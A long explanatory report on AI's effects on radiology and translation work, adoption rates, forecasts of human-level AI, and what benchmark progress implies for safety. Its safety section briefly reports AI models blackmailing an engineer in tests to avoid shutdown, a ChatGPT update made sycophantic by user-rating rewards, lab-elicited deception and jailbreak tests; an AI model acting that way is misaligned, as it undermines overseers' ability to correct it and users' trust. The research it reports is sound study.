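Reading scans faster can also increase demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, productivity at Vancouver General rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, and hospitals laid off no radiologists, according to Mousa. AI could have a similar effect, but it's too early to credit it with the current boom. An ageing population also needs more scans, and by one 2024 estimate only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

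### Translators' work and earnings

Translators have had less protection. Anyone may translate a website without a licence, and for many texts an undetected error does the client little harm. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of Oxford compared US local labour markets between 2010 and 2023. Where people used Google Translate more, employment of translators grew more slowly. The researchers estimate that the country would have had about 28,000 more translation jobs without Google Translate. Because the study compares places, other local changes could explain part of the result. Chat assistants are unlikely to explain all of it, since they did not exist in the early years of the period.

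In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects employment of interpreters and translators together to grow by 2% from 2024 to 2034, which is below the average. Interpreters, who work with speech and often in person, may account for some of that growth.

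Translators' earnings can fall without any change in employment figures, because many clients now pay a reduced rate per word for correcting a machine's draft. If the draft makes a translator 74% faster, as in the Autodesk test, hourly earnings stay the same when the new rate is 57% of the old one. At any lower rate, the translator earns less per hour than before machine translation, and the client saves more than the translator's saved time was worth at the old rate.

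Most machine translation, however, did not replace work by human translators. Google reported in 2016 that it translated 100 billion words a day. A professional translates perhaps 2,500 words a day, so that volume would have required 40 million translators. Nearly all of it was text that nobody would have paid to translate. Cheaper translation greatly increased demand, as cheaper scans did, but machines met the new demand because no rule required a person to sign the result.

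### Chat assistants and the money for research

General chat assistants have moved from the laboratory to everyday use the fastest. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, according to a working paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Drafting and editing suit the technology because users have to read the text anyway, so checking it takes little extra effort.

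The cycle described in the letter works differently for one assistant that can do all four tasks than for separate systems. The money people pay for help with writing also funds better translation, so an improvement too expensive for any translation company may be worthwhile when its cost is spread over every use of the model.

So far, though, investors hoping for later profits have paid for much of the research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Its revenue that year was about $3.7 billion, and investors covered the difference. This still fits the letter, which says that improvements are worth money but not when the money arrives. But if investors come to expect smaller profits, research budgets could shrink while scores are still rising.

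More data from users doesn't always improve a system. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it excessively flattering. The company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. These ratings measured what pleased users at the time, and OpenAI later said that adding them had probably weakened a signal that kept flattery in check.

Investment has nonetheless grown, as the letter's signers expected. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private investment in US AI companies at $285.9 billion in 2025, up from $109.1 billion in 2024. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had capital spending of $9.9 billion in 2015, and in February 2026 it forecast $175–185 billion for the year. Much of Alphabet's capital spending goes to data centres that serve customers, so these figures overstate its spending on research.

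### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption vary greatly because they count different things. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans aged 18 to 64. Microsoft estimates use in each country from device data. Eurostat (the EU's statistical office), the US Census Bureau and the consultancy McKinsey survey firms.

| Group | Share using AI | When | Source |
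|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 16.3% | Second half of 2025 | Microsoft |
| US working-age population | 28.3% | Second half of 2025 | Microsoft |
| US adults aged 18–64 | 54.6% | August 2025 | Bick and colleagues |
| EU firms with at least 10 employees | 20.0% | 2025 | Eurostat |
| US firms | About 18% | Start of 2026 | Census Bureau |
| Organisations in an international survey | 88% | 2025 | McKinsey |

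The first three rows cover generative AI only. Bick's figure for the United States is almost twice Microsoft's, partly because people may report a single try as use, while Microsoft has to infer use of other companies' products from its own data. McKinsey's figure is high because McKinsey counts any regular use in at least one part of an organisation, and its respondents include many large companies. The official surveys are better guides to the typical firm. The Census Bureau's survey, for example, gives a five-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank.

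### The dispute over how fast AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in an April 2025 essay that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. The slides for Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* list four stages that a technology goes through, each with its own speed limit: new methods, products based on them, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by institutions. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they reorganized their buildings and work around many small motors.

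A better model speeds up only the first stage of the move from laboratory to everyday use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a technology, from diffusion, in which people change what they do. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to only 12% in 2024.

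Critics reply that AI has already spread faster than earlier technologies. Vale (2026) reports in *AI Adoption Is Outpacing the Internet* that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found people were adopting AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer or the internet. Bick and colleagues found that three years after each technology's first mass-market product, 54.6% of American adults used generative AI, compared with 19.7% for the personal computer and 30.1% for the internet.

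Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier version of this comparison because computers were expensive, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. They also pointed out that in 2024 about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The first objection is only partly convincing, because a low price does help a technology spread quickly. The second is stronger, but Bick and colleagues estimate that the share of working hours rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025.

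In a 2026 survey of nearly 23,000 physicians by the professional network Doximity, 66% said they used AI daily or weekly, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. Most of that use may be dictation and paperwork, which Narayanan and Kapoor would call mundane. Still, the survey suggests that 2024 was too early to judge how quickly medicine would adopt AI.

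Narayanan and Kapoor note that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose automatically when to use them. This example counts against their argument, because hardly anyone had to learn a new habit. The product changed instead, as it did when Google replaced its translation system in 2016. If AI agents can increasingly fit into existing ways of working, some of the slow human learning in the third stage may turn out to be unnecessary.

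The fourth stage is harder to shorten in this way. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, grants that organisations adopt AI slowly in safety-critical fields, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate the overall impact. Radiology supports Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption, because payment rules and liability do not change when a model improves. AI can also spread when new firms drive out old ones, a process the economist Joseph Schumpeter described and the title of *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) alludes to. A firm built around AI has no old routines to change. Displacement can happen quickly in software or translation, but a new hospital would face the same rules as existing ones.

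The evidence so far suggests that AI spreads slowly where the law requires a person to take responsibility, and quickly where an individual can use the output at once and bear the consequences of mistakes. It therefore gives little support to a single forecast for the whole economy. Slow adoption by institutions also does not delay every effect of AI. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, an attacker can misuse a model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

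## How the milestones changed forecasts of AI

The 2015 letter forecast that AI's impact on society would grow, but gave no date by which machines would match human abilities in general. Other people used the same successes to estimate such a date. Some extrapolated the fall in error rates, while others listed the human abilities that machines had already matched and asked how much was left. Many moved their forecasts earlier because progress had been faster than they expected.

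Surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, under one condition. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI is on a fast path to general ability and an 80% chance that it is on a slow one. A certain milestone has a 50% chance of arriving this year on the fast path and a 10% chance on the slow one. If it arrives, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the fast path to

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 56%

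But if the milestone was equally likely on both paths, perhaps because a system could pass the test by using a shortcut, the probability stays at 20%, even if the result was surprising. Much of the disagreement about forecasts is therefore about which milestones depend on general ability.

### Shakirov's forecast of 2016

In 2016, Vladimir Shakirov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology used all three arguments in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*. Shakirov thought human-level AI had a reasonably high probability of arriving within 5 to 10 years. The review is a useful case because it gives numbers for most steps and the ten years are now over.

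Shakirov started with language models, which researchers score by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 20 equally likely words. In one study, a network with 256 units had a perplexity of 38 and one with 1,024 units had 27. Shakirov predicted less than 20 for 4,096 units and less than 15 for 8,192. A power law through the two measured points gives 19 and 16, so the second prediction was more optimistic than the extrapolation.

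Claude Shannon had measured how well people guess the next letter of a text, and Shakirov used those results to estimate that human perplexity was at least about 12. The review concludes that chatbots able to write reasonable stories and answer with common sense might quite probably appear in 2016. ChatGPT came out six years later. Shakirov was right that better prediction of the next word would lead to such chatbots, which was far from obvious at the time. But nobody knew how low a chatbot's perplexity had to be for it to answer with common sense, so nobody could predict the date from the trend in perplexity.

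A neural network had scored 40.06 BLEU on a Chinese-to-English translation test where a human translation scored 35.76. Training it directly to raise BLEU had lifted its score from 33.2. Shakirov concluded that learning foreign languages was becoming less useful, because machine translation was improving faster than most people can improve their own skills. Ten years later, expert translators still beat the best systems when translating into Japanese and German.

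Shakirov's forecasts for images and speech were better, at least for test scores. Shakirov expected the top-5 error on ImageNet to fall below 2% soon, and by 2020 Google's Noisy Student network had reached 1.3%. For speech, Shakirov expected machines to pass people in 2016. Baidu's error rate on one noisy test had fallen from 68% to 22% in a year, compared with 12% for people, and the same proportional fall the next year would have brought it to 7%. Microsoft announced human parity in October 2016, though on a different test and by a disputed standard. Despite these results, machines still recognized images and speech less reliably than people, because new photographs and short bursts of noise reduced their accuracy far more.

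Shakirov's second argument was based on how much of the human cortex handles tasks that neural networks could already do. Shakirov assigned about 15% of the cortex to each of four functions: low-level vision, recognising images and actions, tracking objects, and speech. Another 10% was for learning from rewards. Shakirov argued that neural networks worked at about human level on all five, and so had matched 70% of the cortex. The other 30% consisted of about 10% for controlling movement and 20% for complex reasoning, language and tool use. Because the cortex has a similar structure throughout, Shakirov saw no particular reason why the rest should be harder to match. Networks had taken less than three years to go from winning the ImageNet contest to beating people on it, and reasoning might take about as long, counting from a promising 2015 chatbot.

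This would have put human-level reasoning in 2018. In 2023, GPT-4 still got most of GPQA's science questions wrong. The argument has several weak steps:

- The 70% was too high even on Shakirov's own figures. In the review's table of speech results, people were still ahead on three of the four tests.
- A benchmark covers only a small part of what a brain region does. A person's visual cortex also copes with unfamiliar scenes, which ImageNet barely tests.
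- The area of a region doesn't measure how hard its work is to reproduce. If the last 20% had been ten times as hard per unit of area as the rest, the networks would have been much less than halfway.

Shakirov underestimated how much a large country or company could spend on AI. Shakirov's review suggests a billion dollars, half for 64,000 graphics chips and half for preparing 2,000 researchers. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 is at least 175 times that amount.

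No system can yet do everything people can, so human-level AI did not arrive within the ten years, at least on a strict definition. One miss can't refute a probabilistic forecast, and Shakirov had compared the debate to a contest that one side might win by 60% to 40%. Several steps in the argument were wrong, but its conclusion now looks more accurate than those of many better-known researchers. Andrew Ng, for example, had spoken of "hundreds of years" before AI might turn evil. Geoffrey Hinton refused to predict anything beyond five years, though his radiology forecast of the same year allowed for ten. Shane Legg of DeepMind has done best so far. In 2011 he gave 2025 as the most likely date and 2028 as the mean.

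### What researchers expected in 2016

Individual forecasts are easy to select with hindsight, so surveys are better evidence of what the field believed. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted (21%) replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers."

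Half the respondents estimated the probability that this would happen within fixed numbers of years, and the other half estimated the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, each put to between 24 and 52 people. Each date below is mid-2016 plus the median predicted wait. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has tested most of these tasks exactly as the survey worded them.

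| Task | Standard | Median date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | A typical clothing shop employee, including speed | 2022 | Late |
| Simple factual questions, using the web | Better than an expert who can also use the web | 2023 | Probably late, since assistants with search still made many errors in 2025 |
| Transcribing speech with noise and varied accents | A typical person | 2024 | Late for some accents and kinds of noise |
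| Translating most kinds of text in popular languages | A fluent speaker with no training in translation | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Open-ended factual questions, using the web | Better than an expert who can also use the web | 2026 | Unclear |
| Proving new theorems, routinely and without help | Publishable in top mathematics journals | 2059 | Decades early, if not yet fully met |

The forecasts for three of this report's four tasks were reasonable, and if anything slightly too early. The survey had no question on ordinary image classification, which many researchers may have considered solved. The largest error was in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof doesn't strictly meet the condition "without help", because a person took part, but it is a much harder result than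 a typical publishable theorem.

Experts had not predicted this even a year earlier. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave AI a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 81%.

### How the overall date moved

Two later surveys asked the same question about high-level machine intelligence. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give comparable figures for all three:

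| Survey | Answers to the main question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |

The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those who received it. Researchers from the original two conferences answered very similarly to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

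Between the first two surveys, machines reached or approached human scores on Switchboard, news translation and SQuAD, yet the 50% date moved by only one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in 2019, also found a 50% date of 2060, although respondents had moved their forecasts for several near-term milestones earlier. The average researcher evidently did not treat success at separate tasks as a sign that general AI was much closer.

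The large change came in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 narrow tasks moved by only one year on average. Among respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities, estimates fell by about 2.7 years for both transcription and translation, 1.6 years for simple factual questions and 2.3 years for open-ended ones. Only the changes for transcription and open-ended questions were statistically significant. The general forecast most likely moved so much more than the narrow ones because a single system could do many things, although respondents weren't asked why they had changed their minds.

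### How far to trust the surveys

Small changes in wording produced large differences in forecasts. In 2023, people who were given years and asked for probabilities implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while people who were given probabilities and asked for years gave a 50% chance within 17 years. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance by 2116, almost 70 years later than for every *task*. Grace and colleagues found this gap surprising because occupations are made up of tasks. It might reflect how people imagine whole jobs, or that this question came after others about truck drivers and surgeons.

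Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that calculating the averages also takes a number of judgements, both in turning three answers into a full curve and in combining the curves. The average can hide disagreement. In 2016, the 50% date was 30 years away for respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America.

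The exact year 2047 therefore means little, but the change from 2060 is more informative because both surveys asked the question in the same ways. The median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus for the first general AI system also moved earlier, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

Forecasts of benchmark scores have had a mixed record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that specialists and people with a strong forecasting record both underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU tests. Respondents to a survey about 2025 did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median forecasts of test scores were about right, although they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Half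 of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in AI safety. Their accuracy on scores supports the 2030 date only if one knows what scores human-level AI would get, and Shakirov's argument about perplexity lacked the same information.

### Are narrow successes steps towards general AI?

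The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of inference the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. The fallacy is the belief that AI lies at the end of a continuous path, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

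*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists this as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, begins with a long list of failed forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised a million fully self-driving cars within a year. The list also includes Legg's 2008 forecast that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, which looks much better now than in 2021.

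The second fallacy is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. People see and move without conscious effort, so they don't notice how complicated these abilities are. Events have supported Mitchell here. The researchers of 2016 expected machines to fold laundry almost four decades before they could do original mathematics, but the mathematics came first. Shakirov made a related mistake by treating perception as nearly solved and reasoning as the main remaining problem.

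The third fallacy is to assume that a program has the ability its name describes. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that a programmer who calls code "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands, and suggested the name "G0034" instead. Mitchell applies this to benchmark names. A system that does well on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset has not necessarily learned to answer questions in general, as Jia and Liang showed by adding sentences to the dataset's passages.

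The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain and could exist without a body. Shakirov had argued that intelligence doesn't need a body, citing people born without arms or legs who became authors and teachers. His evidence is inconclusive because these people still had senses and moved through the world. Language models are stronger evidence for his view, since they learned to prove theorems mostly from text. The need for a body may still help explain why robots lag behind.

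A fixed list of abilities can also lead to the opposite mistake, known as the AI effect, in which people stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler suggested that intelligence, as people define it, is whatever machines haven't done yet. No milestone could count as progress under that definition. But people sometimes have good reason to change their minds about a test. Success on SQuAD showed that a system could find answers in a paragraph without reading it as a person would, which nobody knew for certain beforehand. Writing down the standard in advance, as the surveys did, is a fair way to avoid both mistakes.

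The best reply to the first-step fallacy is that one kind of model now performs all four tasks. Google's Gemini models have transcribed speech for WildASR, diagnosed medical scans, translated for WMT and answered GPQA questions, and they also write software. In 2015, improving a speech recogniser did not enable it to translate. Some of the narrow work also contributed directly to the general systems. Research on translation, for example, produced the Transformer. The comparison with the monkey's climb, which contributed nothing to space flight, is therefore unfair to this research.

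However, this reply supports only part of the old inference. General ability came mostly from training one network to predict text on a huge scale, not from joining a finished recogniser to a finished translator. The error rates of 2015 gave little indication of when such training would work. Doing many tasks also differs from learning a new one on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

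### Forecasts in late 2026

The most prominent forecasts with short timelines now depend on how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than on scores in speech or vision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new estimates on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Once it arrives, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

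Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of so large an effect by November was below 4% under their most aggressive model.

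They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

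The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company over a short period, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution is at most 1.3 and the case is much weaker. The forecasters also could not confidently explain why their earlier model had been wrong. Still, research speed is a more relevant measure than a benchmark score. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had acknowledged that nobody knows what length of coding task AI must be able to complete before it can replace human programmers.

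Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on 27 November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI software can keep producing better AI software while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that this process takes off within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

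Suppose, as an invented example, that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the last, ten doublings take a little over two years. If each takes 20% more time, because good ideas get harder to find or experiments need more chips, ten doublings take 13 years. A small difference in how quickly research gets harder therefore separates a forecast of 2029 from one of about 2040, and nobody has yet measured that rate well.

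Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is a distant date by the standards of late 2026, but the 2023 survey's date for a similar goal was seven years later. In April 2025, Patel introduced a discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with Erdil and a colleague under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". People can soon check what Kokotajlo and Erdil predicted for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

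## What the milestones do and do not show about safety

People who agree about when AI will match human abilities can still disagree about whether it will be safe. They have drawn very different conclusions about safety from progress on the component tasks. The signers of the 2015 letter took it as a reason to start safety research. Others have inferred that better systems are safer, that a low error rate makes a system dependable, or that a skilled system will keep to the task its makers intended.

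### Progress makes safety research timely

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, saw the same progress as the letter's signers but drew the opposite conclusion. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" from the technology he worked on to dangerous AI. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared worrying about an evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when nobody has landed there yet. He argued that AI was still very limited and that almost all its economic value came from supervised learning, which trains systems such as speech recognisers on examples with known answers.

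Ng's best argument was that hype about evil AI was covering up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs to robots (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). A year earlier, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he expected robots to take people's jobs. Translators' loss of income suggests that he was right to worry about work. But people could take both concerns seriously. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research agenda, for example, put jobs and wages first among its short-term priorities.

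The Mars comparison combines two claims, that the danger is distant and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Commenters in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion from the time ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), noticed that Ng had argued only for the first. Working on overpopulation on Mars would be pointless before anyone lives there, so the analogy assumes that early safety work is pointless too.

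Safety research may need to start while dangerous machines are still years away, because it takes time. If a safety method takes ten years to develop and work starts when the machines are five years away, the method will be ready five years late. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the average forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2025. Anyone who accepted that forecast and expected the research to take a decade had a reason to start at once.

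The dangers that AI researchers now study don't require sentience, so Ng's 2017 remark that AI might need hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did, has proved a poor guide to when those dangers would appear. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, regardless of what, if anything, the system experiences. Researchers have already elicited simple cases of deception in laboratories.

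The claim that early work would be useless has held up somewhat better. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described several kinds of accident that developers now have to deal with in language models, so early researchers did identify real problems. Finding remedies was harder. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, described below, some of the most effective remedies involved training a model on advice and stories written by other language models, an approach nobody could have tested in 2015.

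Yann LeCun, who signed the letter, held a position between the two. According to a commenter's summary of a video in the same online discussion, he thought that human-level AI was not near, and that people should talk about the risks but not act yet. Knowing when to start acting is difficult, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for clear evidence can leave society exposed. They report that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows about 35-fold in three years, and a government can spend that long on a major law.

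The milestones mainly support the short-term half of the 2015 agenda. Once hospitals and phone companies use speech recognisers, it is worth knowing how those systems fail in noise. A lower word error rate adds much less to the case for studying machines that surpass people, which the agenda defended by comparing such research to home insurance. The long-term half has still grown since 2015. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's research priorities for 2026 include assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and a companion report covers agents.

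### More capable systems are safer

Many harms come from ordinary mistakes, and better systems make fewer of them. A model that understands instructions well is also less likely to do something its user didn't intend. If safety always improved with ability, companies could make their systems safe by building better products, and separate safety research would be unnecessary.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how far this is true of the tests that researchers use to measure safety:

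1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as MMLU, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score, Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ, where *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s score on test *j*. They chose the weights *w*ⱼ by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It captured about 71%.
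3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
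| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

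For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. ETHICS therefore ranks models much as another test of ability would. The list includes GPQA because researchers also use it to study how people might supervise systems that know more than they do.

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked general ability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when an ordinary gain in ability is presented as progress on safety. One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one version, the context settles the right answer, so the test mostly measures reading comprehension, and its correlation with general ability is 76.8%. In the ambiguous version, the correlation is −37.3%. BBQ included the first version only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety measure.

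The choice of formula can have the same effect. A user who has to decide which answers to check needs calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, mixes calibration with accuracy. For a system that always states the same confidence, one version is

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

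A system that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. One that is right 95% of the time but reports 85% confidence scores much better, at about 0.06, although its confidence matches its accuracy less closely. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

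A high correlation suggests that even an important property will probably improve without special effort, so researchers may do more good elsewhere. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. The weaker results in the table are uncertain. With 26 models, the 95% interval around the figure for jailbreaks runs from roughly −63% to +8%, so resistance might not fall with ability. The result for biological weapons is much clearer, but it is less surprising because the test is a knowledge exam with the scoring reversed. That result still matters because the same knowledge can help a student or an attacker.

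Tests of later models show that capability alone doesn't determine how safely a model behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's models face a fictional dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave than Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation. The later and more capable Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero for misbehavior on these tests, which Anthropic attributes to changes in its safety training.

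### A low average error means reliable use

For an individual user, this inference is often sound. Suppose an assistant makes a harmful error once in 10,000 uses. Someone who uses it ten times a day will encounter one about once every three years, which may be better than a human helper would do. But if people use the assistant 50 million times a day, it makes 5,000 harmful errors every day.

Whether 5,000 harmful errors a day is too many depends on the alternative. If people doing the same work would make a harmful error once in 1,000 times, the assistant prevents 45,000 a day. However, every copy of a model tends to fail on the same inputs, whereas different people make different mistakes. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can appear in all of them at the same time.

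Such a low rate is also hard to measure. A system that fails once in 10,000 times has a 37% chance of getting through a 10,000-item test without a single failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, testers need *n* items in a row without a failure, where

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *n* ≈ 30,000. Most test sets in speech, vision and question answering are smaller than that, and the result would hold only for inputs like those in the test.

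Errors also accumulate when systems work in sequence. Suppose a voice assistant transcribes a request, translates it and then answers it, and each stage is right 95% of the time. If the stages fail independently, all three are right

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86%

of the time. Longer tasks are more demanding. An agent that needs 20 correct steps and gets each one right 99% of the time finishes without an error only 82% of the time. To reach 90%, it would need about 99.5% per step.

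In practice, the stages aren't independent. If all three stages fail on the same difficult recordings, the assistant could be right as often as 95% of the time. A later stage can also repair an earlier mistake, as when a language model uses context to correct a garbled word. The 86% figure is a rough estimate and may be too low.

When one system checks another, it catches fewer errors if both have the same weaknesses. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% of errors together let only 0.25% through, but if they miss the same errors, 5% get through. This could happen in a team of agents that all use the same underlying model. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a lead agent divides a literature review among several others, and a mistake by one of them can spread to the rest. They add that evidence of such failures outside the laboratory was still limited.

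The largest change in risk comes when a transcript triggers an action. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave speech systems as an example of AI with relatively little potential for harm, because they only present output to a user. It contrasted them with systems that control industrial processes, whose mistakes people can't always correct in time. A speech recogniser connected to an agent belongs in the second group, even if its word error rate hasn't changed.

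Suppose a user says "pay fifteen dollars" and the transcript reads "pay fifty dollars". If the user sees the transcript on a screen first, they can correct the mistake. If the transcript goes straight to an agent with access to a bank account, the agent pays fifty dollars before anyone checks, and it may base its next steps on the wrong balance.

Engineers can restore the check by having the agent ask for confirmation. Let *p* be the probability that the transcript is right, *L* the loss if the agent acts on a wrong one, and *k* the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile when

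(1 − *p*) × *L* > *k*

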